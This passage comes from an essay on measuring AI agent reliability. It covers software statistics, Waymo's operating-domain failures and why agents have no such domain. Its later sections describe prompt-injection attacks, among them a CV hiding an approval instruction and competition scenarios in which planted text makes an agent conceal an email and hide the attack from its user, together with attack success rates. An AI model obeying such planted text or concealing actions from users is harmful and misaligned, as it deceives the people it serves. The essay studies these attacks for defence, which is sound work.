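Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that act rarely in service but that engineers can test quickly. A program that receives one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, could demonstrate their one-in-a-billion target in about 16 months. Agents seem to fit this exception because a developer can run thousands of trial tasks in parallel, but someone has to judge whether each result was right, which Butler and Finelli note often takes longer than producing it. Automatic checks can catch a deleted table, but a person may need an hour to find a subtly wrong change to a customer's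 accounts. A trial database also lacks most of the oddities of a real one.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion to Butler and Finelli by a different route. Their method, Bayesian inference, starts from what an observer believed before the test and updates it with the results. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the chance that a program runs for a further t hours without failing, after t₀ hours without failing, is

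t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, then, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but an observer can be 95% sure only of the next 53. The observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds of a billion more.

An observer can start with stronger beliefs about a system's reliability, but the conclusion then rests mostly on those beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini consider someone who will test a system for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a 50% chance that it will run for a million hours without failure. That person must more or less believe the claim before the test begins. Good development methods justify some prior confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini found that combining such evidence with testing only modestly increases the reliability that can be claimed.

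Software may be very reliable even when testing cannot demonstrate it. Littlewood and Strigini point to American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. Those statistics came from many switches in long service, so nobody had them when the first switch was installed. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability by statistical testing.

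### Carrying evidence over to a new version

The 1993 arguments are discouraging even for a program that stays the same. Developers of agents change their programs every few weeks, and would like to count the old version's record towards the new one.

Littlewood and Strigini were wary of this. A bad fix can do unlimited damage, and the only way they saw to become confident in a fix was to run the new program for a long time without trouble. They also asked how far a developer's past successes should reassure anyone about its next product. With no other information, after n successes in n attempts, the expected chance that the next one succeeds is

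(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After ten good releases, a developer would have about a one in twelve chance of a bad eleventh. The formula assumes the releases are similar, which Littlewood and Strigini thought was probably generous.

Regulators nevertheless accept safety arguments that compare a new system with an old one. French railway rules require a changed system to be at least as safe overall as it was before, and American regulators approve some medical devices because they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) note in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that such claims come up in the licensing of critical systems in many fields.

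Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) showed in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that the argument requires an assessor to hold two beliefs, one about how good the old system was and one about how likely it is that the new one is no worse. Their method then finds the worst expected failure rate for the new system that is consistent with both.

Suppose that the old system fails exactly once in 1,000 uses, and that the assessor is 90% sure the replacement is no worse. In the other 10% of cases, nothing excludes a replacement that fails every time. The worst expected failure rate is therefore

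0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.10

or about one use in ten. However long the old system's record, it gives little assurance until somebody tests the new one. The table shows what testing adds if the assessor is 99% sure that the old system failed at most once in 1,000 uses, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. In the last column, the assessor also sees a 50% chance that the old system had no faults at all.

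| Failure-free tests of the new system | Worst expected failure rate | The same, if the old system may have been faultless |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1 in 1,000 | 4.7 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.04 in 1,000 | 0.36 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 in 1,000 | 0.04 in 1,000 |

A small amount of testing rules out a disastrous replacement. But unless the assessor believes the old system may have been faultless, the expected failure rate never falls below 1 in 1,000, however many tests the new system passes. The assessor has assumed only that the old system was at least that good and that the new one is no worse, so the worst case is always that both fail at exactly that rate. An engineer might defend a 50% chance of perfection for a small reactor-protection program, but it is hard to imagine anyone defending it for an agent built on a language model.

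A detailed estimate of the old system's failure rate also lowers the floor, but the floor then depends on the assessor's confidence in the replacement. In one of the paper's examples, the old system's estimated rate averages 1 in 1,000 but could be much lower. An assessor who is 90% sure the new system is no worse can never claim a failure rate below about 1 in 10,000 for it, while one who is 99% sure can get down to about 1 in 100,000.

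Taking the old system's record into account can even increase the testing needed. In a second example, with a slightly different estimate of the old system's rate, an assessor who is 90% sure that the new system is no worse than the old one needs 100,000 clean tests to support a rate of 1.14 in 10,000. An assessor who ignored the old system and used the standard formula at 99% confidence would need about 40,000. If the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse, the old record does reduce the testing needed, so 100,000 tests support a rate for which the standard formula would require 175,000. These comparisons are rough because the method that uses the old record gives an average, while the standard formula gives a limit.

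Littlewood and colleagues also found that treating a new system as equal to the old one before testing can be optimistic, even when the new system is certainly no worse. Suppose the old system fails either once in 10,000 uses or once in 100, with equal probability. If an assessor assumes the same of the new system and it then passes 1,000 tests without failure, the higher rate becomes very unlikely, because a system that bad would almost never pass. The expected failure rate is then about 1 in 10,000. But suppose the new system fixed the worst faults, so that it fails once in 1,000 uses where the old one would have failed once in 100. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses passes 1,000 tests more than a third of the time, so the tests can't rule out that rate, and the expected failure rate is about 3.6 in 10,000. This estimate is higher, even though the new system is at least as good in every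 case, because the improvement made the clean result less informative.

For an agent, all of this depends on how sure a developer can be that an update hasn't made severe failures more likely. Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code in 2026 and OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT all made a product worse in ways their developers did not expect. Those faults were common, and users soon noticed them. An update that made a one-in-a-million failure ten times more frequent would be much harder to notice. Unless the update is small and well understood, 99% confidence seems too high.

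The same reasoning applies when the software stays the same but its environment changes, because the assessor then needs to believe that the new environment is no harder than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of the European rocket Ariane 5. Its developers reused a guidance component from Ariane 4, believing that the new conditions were no more demanding, but the first flight, in 1996, showed that they were harsher.

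### Sixty days of agent work

Suppose an agent completes 1 million tasks a day for 60 days without a severe failure. By the rule of three, its severe failure rate is at most

3 / 60,000,000 = 5 in 100 million tasks

with 95% confidence. Few other machines could build up a record this fast. In about a month, this agent completes as many tasks as the world's jets made flights in 2025. Each extra flight needs an aircraft and a crew, while a developer can start another thousand copies of an agent in minutes.

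At a million tasks a day, the limit still allows one severe failure every 20 days. If each failure cost $10 million, the expected loss could be as high as 50 cents a task, which may be more than the task is worth. If an average task takes six minutes, the agent has worked for 6 million hours, and the limit is 5 severe failures in 10 million hours. That is 500 times the rate in the FAA's standard for catastrophic failures.

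A failure-free record also applies only to one agent configuration. At the pace of Anthropic's Opus releases, a 60-day record would be complete at about the time the next version replaced the agent's model. Pan and colleagues advise developers to retest the affected parts whenever they change a model, instruction, tool or workflow, because the earlier evidence may no longer hold. Customers also give the same model different instructions, tools and permissions. If the million daily tasks are spread evenly over 1,000 customers, each with its own configuration, each configuration has a 60-day record of only 60,000 tasks, and the upper limit on its failure rate is 5 in 100,000. The true limit probably lies between that figure and the limit for all the tasks combined, because the configurations share a model and will have many faults in common.

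The rule of three also assumes independent tasks. If most of the 60 million tasks are repeats of 10,000 routine jobs, and the agent either handles a job correctly or gets it wrong every time, the record is closer to 10,000 trials than to 60 million. It would still be good evidence about those jobs, but very weak evidence about a new one. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) derives limits from failure-free tests without assuming independence, but a developer would still have to work out how varied its agent's tasks had been.

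A change in the mix of tasks weakens the limit even if the agent stays the same. Suppose 1% of the 60 million tasks involved changing a live database, and only those tasks could go severely wrong. The clean record then rests on 600,000 database tasks, which limits their failure rate to 5 in a million. If customers come to trust the agent and database work grows from 1% of tasks to 20%, the limit for an average task rises twentyfold, to 1 in a million. The clean record would then be consistent with one severe failure a day instead of one every 20 days.

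Developers can partly avoid this by keeping a separate count for each kind of task and applying the rule to each. The limits will be weaker because each count is smaller, but they will still hold if the mix of tasks changes. The counts also need to be complete. If customers report only half of the severe failures, the true limit is twice as high. Outsiders rarely see task counts, so they usually can't do the calculation.

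### A trend that disappeared

The rule of three applies to records with no failures, but a developer whose agent has already failed will want to know whether it is improving. Pan and colleagues examined a similar question using four companies' tests of self-driving cars on California's public roads between December 2017 and November 2019. California required the companies to report every disengagement, which is when a car leaves self-driving mode, and the data included 479 of them. The companies also reported their mileage, so Pan and colleagues could estimate how the disengagement rate per mile changed from month to month.

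| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated change in the rate each month | Distinguishable from no change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | No |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | Yes |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | Yes |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | No |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because it drove by far the most miles. Its rate also seemed to be falling, with an estimated slope of −0.021 on a logarithmic scale and a standard error of 0.011. This is weak evidence of improvement, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

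The standard error of 0.011 assumes that disengagements happen independently, but the variance of Waymo's monthly counts around the trend was about twice what independence predicts. Pan and colleagues widened the standard error to 0.016 to allow for this, and the apparent improvement was no longer distinguishable from zero. With the wider standard error, the estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about 70% to a rise of more than a quarter over two years. Pan and colleagues did not establish why the counts varied so much. Disengagements may have clustered in particular months, or Waymo may have changed its fleet or its routes.

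Cruise and Pony AI still showed improvement after the same correction. The Zoox result means little because the company had driven only about 100,000 miles. Disengagements are also an imperfect measure of safety, since a car can do something dangerous without anyone taking over. Pan and colleagues conclude that the honest response to Waymo's figures was to keep monitoring rather than report progress.

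Agent failures probably cluster at least as much. One faulty update can affect thousands of customers in a day, and one unusual database can cause the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose a developer wants to show that a new version fails severely 40% less often than the old one over the same number of tasks. If failures were independent, the developer would need about 40 severe failures from the old version and 24 from the new one to distinguish the difference from chance. With as much extra variation as in Waymo's counts, the developer would need about twice as many of each. Developers would not want to wait for that many failures if each one were something like a deleted customer database.

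## Defined operating conditions and open-ended tasks

Companies that run driverless taxis state in advance where, when and in what weather their cars will drive. Aircraft manufacturers similarly specify limits on speed, altitude and weight. Readers of Waymo's crash figures can therefore find out roughly which roads they cover. Few AI agents come with a comparable statement, and it is hard to see how anyone would write one for the most general agents.

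### How a driverless car's limits work

Engineers take most of their terms for driving automation from *J3016* (2021), published by SAE International, a professional body for vehicle engineers. It defines six levels of automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). A system's operational design domain is the set of stated conditions it was designed for, such as place, road type, weather and speed. Waymo's taxis are level 4, which means they drive without human supervision but only inside their domain. A level 5 car could drive anywhere a person could.

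The manufacturer first lists the operating conditions. ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, sorts them into three groups. Scenery covers the road, including temporary features such as roadworks. Environmental conditions cover rain, fog, light and mobile coverage. Dynamic elements cover other traffic and the car's own speed. A manufacturer might include only city streets within a certain boundary, in no more than moderate rain. AVSC, an industry consortium on automated vehicles, has published its own list of variables for fleets like Waymo's.

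The car then has to detect when it is about to leave its domain. This is easy for some conditions. The car tracks its position, so its route planner can avoid streets outside the boundary, and the operator can call the fleet in when a storm is forecast. Roadworks that appeared overnight are much harder, because the car has to recognise them with the same cameras and software that they might confuse, and if it doesn't, it can't detect that it has left its domain.

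J3016 uses "fallback" for the response when a car leaves its domain or something breaks. At level 3, the system asks a person in the driving seat to take over. At level 4, the system must reach a minimal risk condition without a person's help. This is a stable, stopped state that makes a crash less likely when the trip can't continue, and reaching it often means pulling over. If a failure leaves the system unable to steer, as a complete loss of power would, the vehicle should brake to a controlled stop wherever it is. J3016 calls this a "failure mitigation strategy" instead, because a car stopped in the middle of a road may not be very safe.

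An airliner's equivalent of a domain is its approved flight envelope, the combinations of speed, altitude, weight and load in which it may fly. The approved limits include margins. Under US rules, a large airliner's structure must withstand 2.5 times the force of gravity without lasting damage and 1.5 times that load without breaking. Test pilots also fly the aircraft faster than airlines are allowed to. Leaving the envelope is fairly easy to detect because instruments measure most of the quantities that define it. On newer aircraft, the flight controls also stop pilots from exceeding some of the limits.

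An aircraft's automation can detect that it has left its operating conditions only if its instruments work. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, the aircraft lost its automatic protection against stalling, and the crew stalled it. All 228 people on board died. Still, airspeed is a number that can be checked against a limit, whereas no instrument on a car measures whether a school bus is still loading children.

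### School buses in Austin

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In October 2025, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove past one. NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and judged that similar incidents had probably already happened.

When Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025, it explained why some of its cars had driven past stopped school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's software includes a feature that moves the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, when a car had correctly stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the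 bus and drove on with the stop arm still out.

The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo found the cause in October and installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

This all happened inside Waymo's domain, on ordinary streets where its cars were supposed to be able to drive, and no part had broken. Two sensible rules conflicted, one about stopping for school buses and one about not blocking them, and an update gave priority to the wrong one. A domain only lists the conditions that a car should be able to handle. Whether the car can handle them depends on its software, which may change while the list stays the same.

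The problem continued after the correction. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car, which had stopped correctly, drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

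In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools another six. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. Neither side has published how many stopped school buses the cars met, so outsiders can't calculate whether the failure rate has fallen.

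### Widening the domain in steps

Waymo has expanded gradually, usually by adding one area or type of road at a time. In California it needs approval from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars. The DMV approved a larger Northern California area on 21 November 2025, according to a map published by the state's utilities regulator, the CPUC. Waymo opened freeways to paying customers in 2025, at first only in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix and only for riders who had opted in, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts 15 metropolitan areas with driverless rides a year later, only some of which had ever had freeway service.

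Waymo has also had to remove conditions from its domain:

| Date | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Freeways added in three areas | Planned expansion |
| April 2026 | Tighter weather limits | A car drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio |
| May 2026 | Freeways removed | Cars drove into construction zones |
| By October 2026 | Freeways restored | Waymo had taken corrective action |
| November 2026 | Freeways removed again | More construction zones, and a car that tried to pass a police roadblock |

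The flooded road shows how a car can enter conditions that its operating limits are meant to exclude. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* explains that the software recognised the water and slowed the car, but still let it drive in. According to the recall notice quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the construction-zone problems occurred because the cars sometimes failed to recognise the zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

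On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then suspended freeway service in other states too. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows its corrections work. Later that month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, listing eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, notes that none involved a collision or an injury. The incidents would therefore not have affected Waymo's crash rates, which exclude freeways anyway.

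These failures show that a domain doesn't guarantee safe driving inside it, but also that a company can narrow the domain when problems appear. Waymo could take its cars off freeways within days and keep running half a million trips a week on other roads, and its record on city streets remained as informative as before. Regulators can narrow a domain too. According to the California State Assembly (2026), the DMV gained new enforcement tools in April 2026, and its order that November restricted one type of road without closing the service.

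### Why agents have no such list

A developer who tried to write a domain for a general-purpose agent would have trouble with the first step, because people give agents tasks in ordinary language. "Clean up the customer list" could mean merging duplicate entries or deleting everyone who hasn't bought anything for two years, and the right reading may depend on something the user never wrote down.

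An agent can also combine its tools. With 20 tools and ten steps, it could use them in 20¹⁰ different sequences, or about 10 trillion, not counting the choice of file or web address at each step. Most of those sequences are pointless, but nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of the sensible ones.

Cars also face endless possible situations, but a few conditions known before the trip, such as road type, speed and weather, predict much of how difficult the drive will be. Nobody has found equally good predictors for agents. Two almost identical requests may lead to very different work, because the difficulty lies in files that the agent hasn't opened yet. A folder labelled "test" might contain the password to a live database. The agent may also visit websites that no tester saw, including some written to mislead it.

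Osogami (2025) argues in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* that safety rules that depend on the environment's state are hard to apply in complex, open-ended environments, because that state is hard to define or observe. The actions available to an agent are much easier to list.

In a small experiment described in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave a small language model tools for reading and writing files. It reliably followed long, detailed, multi-file instructions but failed on deliberately vague tasks, sometimes because it gave up too early and sometimes because it did not explore enough. The model was far weaker than those in today's commercial agents, so its failures are weak evidence of how often commercial agents fail. However, stronger agents also tend to be less reliable on open-ended benchmarks than on structured ones.

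### Stopping can do harm

Stopping, the obvious fallback when an agent detects that it can't handle a situation, isn't always safe even for cars. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in traffic and caused gridlock. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

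Agents more often face the problem that stopping can cause harm, because they often change things in several steps. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's 1 million customer accounts to a new database, and stops after 600,000 because it finds records that don't fit the new format. If the shop's website still uses the old database, no harm has been done and somebody can deal with the records later. But if the agent has already switched the website to the new database, 400,000 customers can't log in. Switching back would let them in, but it would lose any orders the other customers have placed since the switch. Continuing the move would mean guessing what the odd records mean.

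Pausing to ask for help can also cause problems. Databases often lock records while a change is under way, so an agent that stops midway to wait for a person's approval may prevent everyone else from using those records.

Payments have a similar problem. If an agent sends a supplier $20,000 and the connection fails before the bank replies, the agent can't tell whether the payment went through. Stopping there may leave the supplier unpaid, and trying again may pay the supplier twice.

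Software engineers have partial solutions to both problems. Many payment systems let the sender attach a unique reference, so the bank ignores a repeated request. A database transaction makes a group of changes take effect together or not at all, so an interruption leaves the old data intact. These methods work best within a single system. If a task also involves sending emails and ordering stock from another company, no transaction covers all of it.

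So agents don't have a general equivalent of pulling over. Someone has to work out the safe stopping points for each kind of task before it starts, as airlines do. An airliner can't stop in mid-air, and in doubtful weather US rules require it to carry enough fuel to reach its destination, fly on to another airport and stay in the air for 45 more minutes. For the database move, the equivalent would be to keep the old database up to date until someone has checked the new one, which costs money, as the extra fuel does.

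### Substitutes for a domain

Pan and colleagues propose a written operating envelope for AI systems. In their view, a reliability claim is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence gathered under those conditions. For an agent, the description would cover its intended users, the kinds of input it will receive, the tools it relies on, how much its circumstances may drift, and any hostile conditions.

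They would also give each agent a written procedure, much like one for a junior employee, that lists what it may use, what it must never do, when to stop or ask, and which actions need a person's confirmation. Because an agent may not follow its instructions, they want separate software to enforce these rules and treat the agent "as if it were an untrusted service account".

An envelope like this would make developers' claims much easier to check. A customer could see that a failure rate came from, say, 60,000 refund requests in English, and would know not to rely on it for anything else. The envelope would be less useful for detecting when an agent has left it, because "the kinds of input it will receive" describes past requests, and a new request can look like the old ones while needing something different. The evidence would also go out of date whenever the developer changed the agent.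 None of Pan and colleagues' three case studies involves an agent that uses tools, so nobody yet knows how well the method works for them.

A simpler approach is to treat the agent's permissions as its domain. An agent without access to the payroll system can't change anyone's salary, however badly it misunderstands its task. This boundary is easier to enforce than a car's, because the payroll system only has to check permissions to reject a request, while a car has to recognise complicated conditions such as a construction zone.

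Permissions limit what an agent can access, but they don't ensure that it uses that access correctly. An agent that may edit customer records can edit the wrong customer's record. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current to a technician, who follows it. The assistant would not have exceeded its permissions. Likewise, the Waymo cars that passed school buses were on streets where they were allowed to drive.

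Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. An agent that can read a customer list and send emails can send the list to a stranger. Many useful tasks still need broad permissions, and the agent in the database example could not finish the job without permission to change live data. When agents delegate work to other agents, the limits on what they may do can weaken. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which some chains of agents exceeded their authorisation more often as the chains grew longer, even while they completed more tasks.

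Osogami suggests that regulators limit the number of actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. If experience shows that sequences of up to 49 actions carry a very low risk, an agent may take 50, and the limit can rise as evidence builds up. This resembles the way Waymo adds new areas to its map. The EU's AI Act instead presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Osogami argues that this misses agents that get much of their ability from computation while they work.

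Actions are easy to count, and counting them doesn't require describing the agent's surroundings. But the count is a poor measure of ordinary harm, because a single action can delete a database. Osogami assumes that developers can identify harmful actions in advance and exclude them, but the same delete command is harmless on a test copy and disastrous on the original. The count also depends on the definition of an action, since an agent can write a script with a thousand commands and run it in a single step.

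Osogami is mainly concerned with human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes, which might well require long sequences of actions. But evidence that would justify a higher limit is very hard to gather for such catastrophes, because even thousands of runs without a failure can't rule out a very rare one.

A limit on autonomy also depends on the person who checks the agent when it reaches the limit. In Austin, the remote assistant wrongly answered a single yes-or-no question about a school bus. Someone who reviews 50 steps of an agent's work several times an hour will probably miss more.

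### Agents with narrow jobs

Some agents have something close to a defined operating domain. A shop's customer-service agent might handle only questions about orders, returns and delivery, with one tool to look up an order and another to give refunds of up to $50. The developer can list the types of request and test each one. The agent can usually stop safely by handing the conversation to a member of staff, since waiting may annoy a customer but rarely harms them.

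The limits also cap losses. If the agent handles 10,000 conversations a day and wrongly refunds the full $50 in 1% of them, the shop loses $5,000 a day. If it did so in every conversation, the shop would lose $500,000 a day.

The domain is still less clearly bounded than it looks. Customers can type anything, so the agent has to identify which requests fall outside its job, and it may get that wrong. It can also make mistakes on questions within its job. Air Canada's chatbot, which could only answer questions, gave a customer wrong information about discounted fares for bereaved travellers, a subject it was meant to handle. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him.

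Engineering may offer better candidates for narrow agents than customer service does. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, survey agents for power grids, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing and communication networks. Engineers in these fields already know many of the limits a system must respect, such as the load a power line can carry, and they can test an agent's proposals in simulators. Al-Refai and colleagues want to adapt the car industry's approach of defining the conditions in which a system may operate, detecting when it leaves them and falling back safely. They also propose graded certification like that used in aviation and car-making. But they found that agents in all four fields lacked safety guarantees that would hold when conditions changed.

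The reply that narrow agents have a usable domain is therefore largely right, and their failure rates deserve more trust as a result. But it doesn't help much with the agents companies most want to use for open-ended work, such as writing software or running parts of a business, because a tight domain would make them much less useful. Narrow agents also tend to gain new tools over time. Their developers could copy Waymo by adding one kind of request at a time, counting failures separately for each, and withdrawing any that go badly. But most would not need a regulator's permission to expand, as Waymo does in California, and no regulator could order them to scale back.

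## Accidental failures and deliberate attacks

A shop's refund agent may handle honest customers correctly 99.9% of the time, but that figure does little to predict what happens when a dishonest customer spends an evening looking for a request that makes it pay out. The accident rates of jets and driverless cars were recorded when almost nobody was trying to break the machines, and the statistics behind those rates depend on that condition.

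### Why accidents have a rate

An engineer who runs a thousand pumps can count how many wear out in a year. Software doesn't wear out, but a faulty program may give the wrong result every time it meets a certain input, so chance enters through how often that input turns up:

failure rate = sum over all kinds of input of (share of inputs of that kind × chance of failing on it)

Suppose an accounting program fails on any invoice that combines two unusual features, and one genuine invoice in 10 million does. A company that processes a million invoices a day will see the failure about once every ten days. It can rely on that rate as long as its suppliers keep sending the same mix of invoices. But an attacker who knows about the fault can put both features into every invoice they send, and the program will fail on all of them. The program hasn't changed, but the attacker now decides how often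 the two features appear together.

An attacker will look for the input most likely to make an agent fail and use it. The failure rate in ordinary use is an average dominated by common inputs, so a developer could make an agent ten times more reliable on everyday requests without reducing its failure rate on the inputs an attacker would choose.

Reliability researchers know this and mostly set attacks aside. Rabanser and colleagues measure how agents cope with natural variation and accidental faults, and explicitly exclude attacks. Pan and colleagues list hostile inputs among the ways to speed up testing, much as engineers run a component hot to make it wear out sooner. They can convert the result into an ordinary failure rate because they know how temperature affects wear. Nobody has a formula for converting between an agent's failure rate under attack and its rate in ordinary use.

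### Separate rules for safety and security

Transport engineers handle accidents and attacks under separate rules. Boeing and Airbus exclude hostile acts from their accident statistics, so they don't count the 298 people who died when a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014. Aircraft manufacturers follow one industry standard for software safety, DO-178C, and another for security, DO-326A.

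Car makers draw a similar distinction. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, and engineers using it estimate how often drivers will be in a situation where the malfunction matters. ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers attacks. Attacks have no stable rate to measure, so engineers estimate how feasible an attack is, which they can judge from the time, expertise and equipment it would take.

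In 2015, two researchers showed that they could take control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while somebody was driving it. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. No criminal was known to have used the flaw, so a regulator who looked only at crash records would have missed it.

### False satellite signals

Many flight crews now encounter spoofing in ordinary service. In these attacks, someone broadcasts false satellite-navigation signals so that a receiver calculates the wrong position or time. OPSGROUP, a membership organisation for pilots and flight planners, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day by August. Sweden, Poland and several of their neighbours told the UN's aviation agency that interference had affected almost 123,000 flights in their region in the first four months of 2025. That total also includes jamming,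 which blocks the real signal instead of imitating it.

Spoofing can make an aircraft's terrain-warning system sound an alarm when no terrain is nearby. After repeated false alarms, crews may start to ignore the system or switch it off, although terrain warnings are a major reason airworthy aircraft now rarely fly into the ground. The equipment was no worse in 2024 than in 2022, but its false-alarm rate rose because wars had changed the signals around it. Nobody could have predicted that rise from earlier flights, however many there were.

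Most of these signals are meant to confuse drones and missiles, so airliners are usually not the intended target. Crews can also fall back on inertial navigation, ground radio beacons and controllers with radar. An agent that reads a hostile web page is often in a worse position, because the page was written to target agents and the agent may have no second source to check it against.

### Why agents meet hostile text in ordinary work

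In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts instructions in material that an agent reads so that the agent will follow them. David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A recruiter uses a language model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve them. The model treats the line as an instruction.

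Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an old attack in which a website visitor types a database command into a form and the database runs it. Programmers can now reliably prevent SQL injection by passing the visitor's text to the database as data, which the database never runs as a command. Language models have no equivalent protection. They receive the developer's instructions and outside text in the same stream and predict what should come next. Developers can mark the outside text or train the model to give it less weight, but David C regards these measures as attempts to add a distinction that the technology lacks. He thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

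Most agents routinely read text written by strangers. An email assistant reads whatever arrives, a coding agent reads comments written by people outside the company, and a shopping agent reads reviews and advertisements. Attackers can put text where an agent will find it, without getting into the customer's systems or choosing a victim. One hostile passage on a public page can affect any agent that reads it, as Anthropic points out in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), the safety report that accompanies the model.

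### Repeated attempts

The formula for a clean run of tasks also applies to attacks. If each try works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n tries works is

1 − (1 − p)^n

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. The table gives this chance for other success rates.

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
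|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If a defence lets through a tenth as many attacks, an attacker needs about ten times as many tries to succeed, which may take little effort if the attacks are automated.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can overstate how fast the risk grows. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan found that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one try, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the tries had been independent, the rates would have been 38% within ten and 99% within 100. The measured rates are lower because some situations are much easier to attack than others, and extra tries achieve little against the hard ones.

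Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 show how uneven attack success can be. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where the model operated a computer through its screen. Only 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts worked, about 15 in all, but all of them were in the same scenario, where the success rate was therefore about 7.5%. The average doesn't match the rate in any of the 14 scenarios, and a real attacker who found the weak one would have no reason to try the rest.

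### What the public competitions found

Gray Swan runs competitions in which members of the public try to make agents misbehave. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. About 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every type of rule the organisers tested. When the organisers tried a selection of the attacks on the models, one try per rule broke between 20% and 60% of the rules, and ten tries per rule broke nearly all of them for most models.

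*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition that dealt only with text hidden in material the agent reads. The attacker controlled one item, such as an email or a code comment, and tried to make the agent take a specific harmful action. In one scenario, the attacker had to get the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer also gave the user no sign of what had happened.

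The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate, at 0.5%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, at 8.5%. But attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, and participants did not run out of attacks that worked, even on the most resistant models.

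Competitors could see the agent's conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that criminals usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. They didn't test attackers who adapt to the agent's replies over several turns.

### Do newer models resist better?

The 2026 system cards suggest that they do. Anthropic and OpenAI each compared a new flagship model with its predecessor. In the table, the rates for OpenAI's automated attacker are 100% minus the success rates OpenAI published for the defending model.

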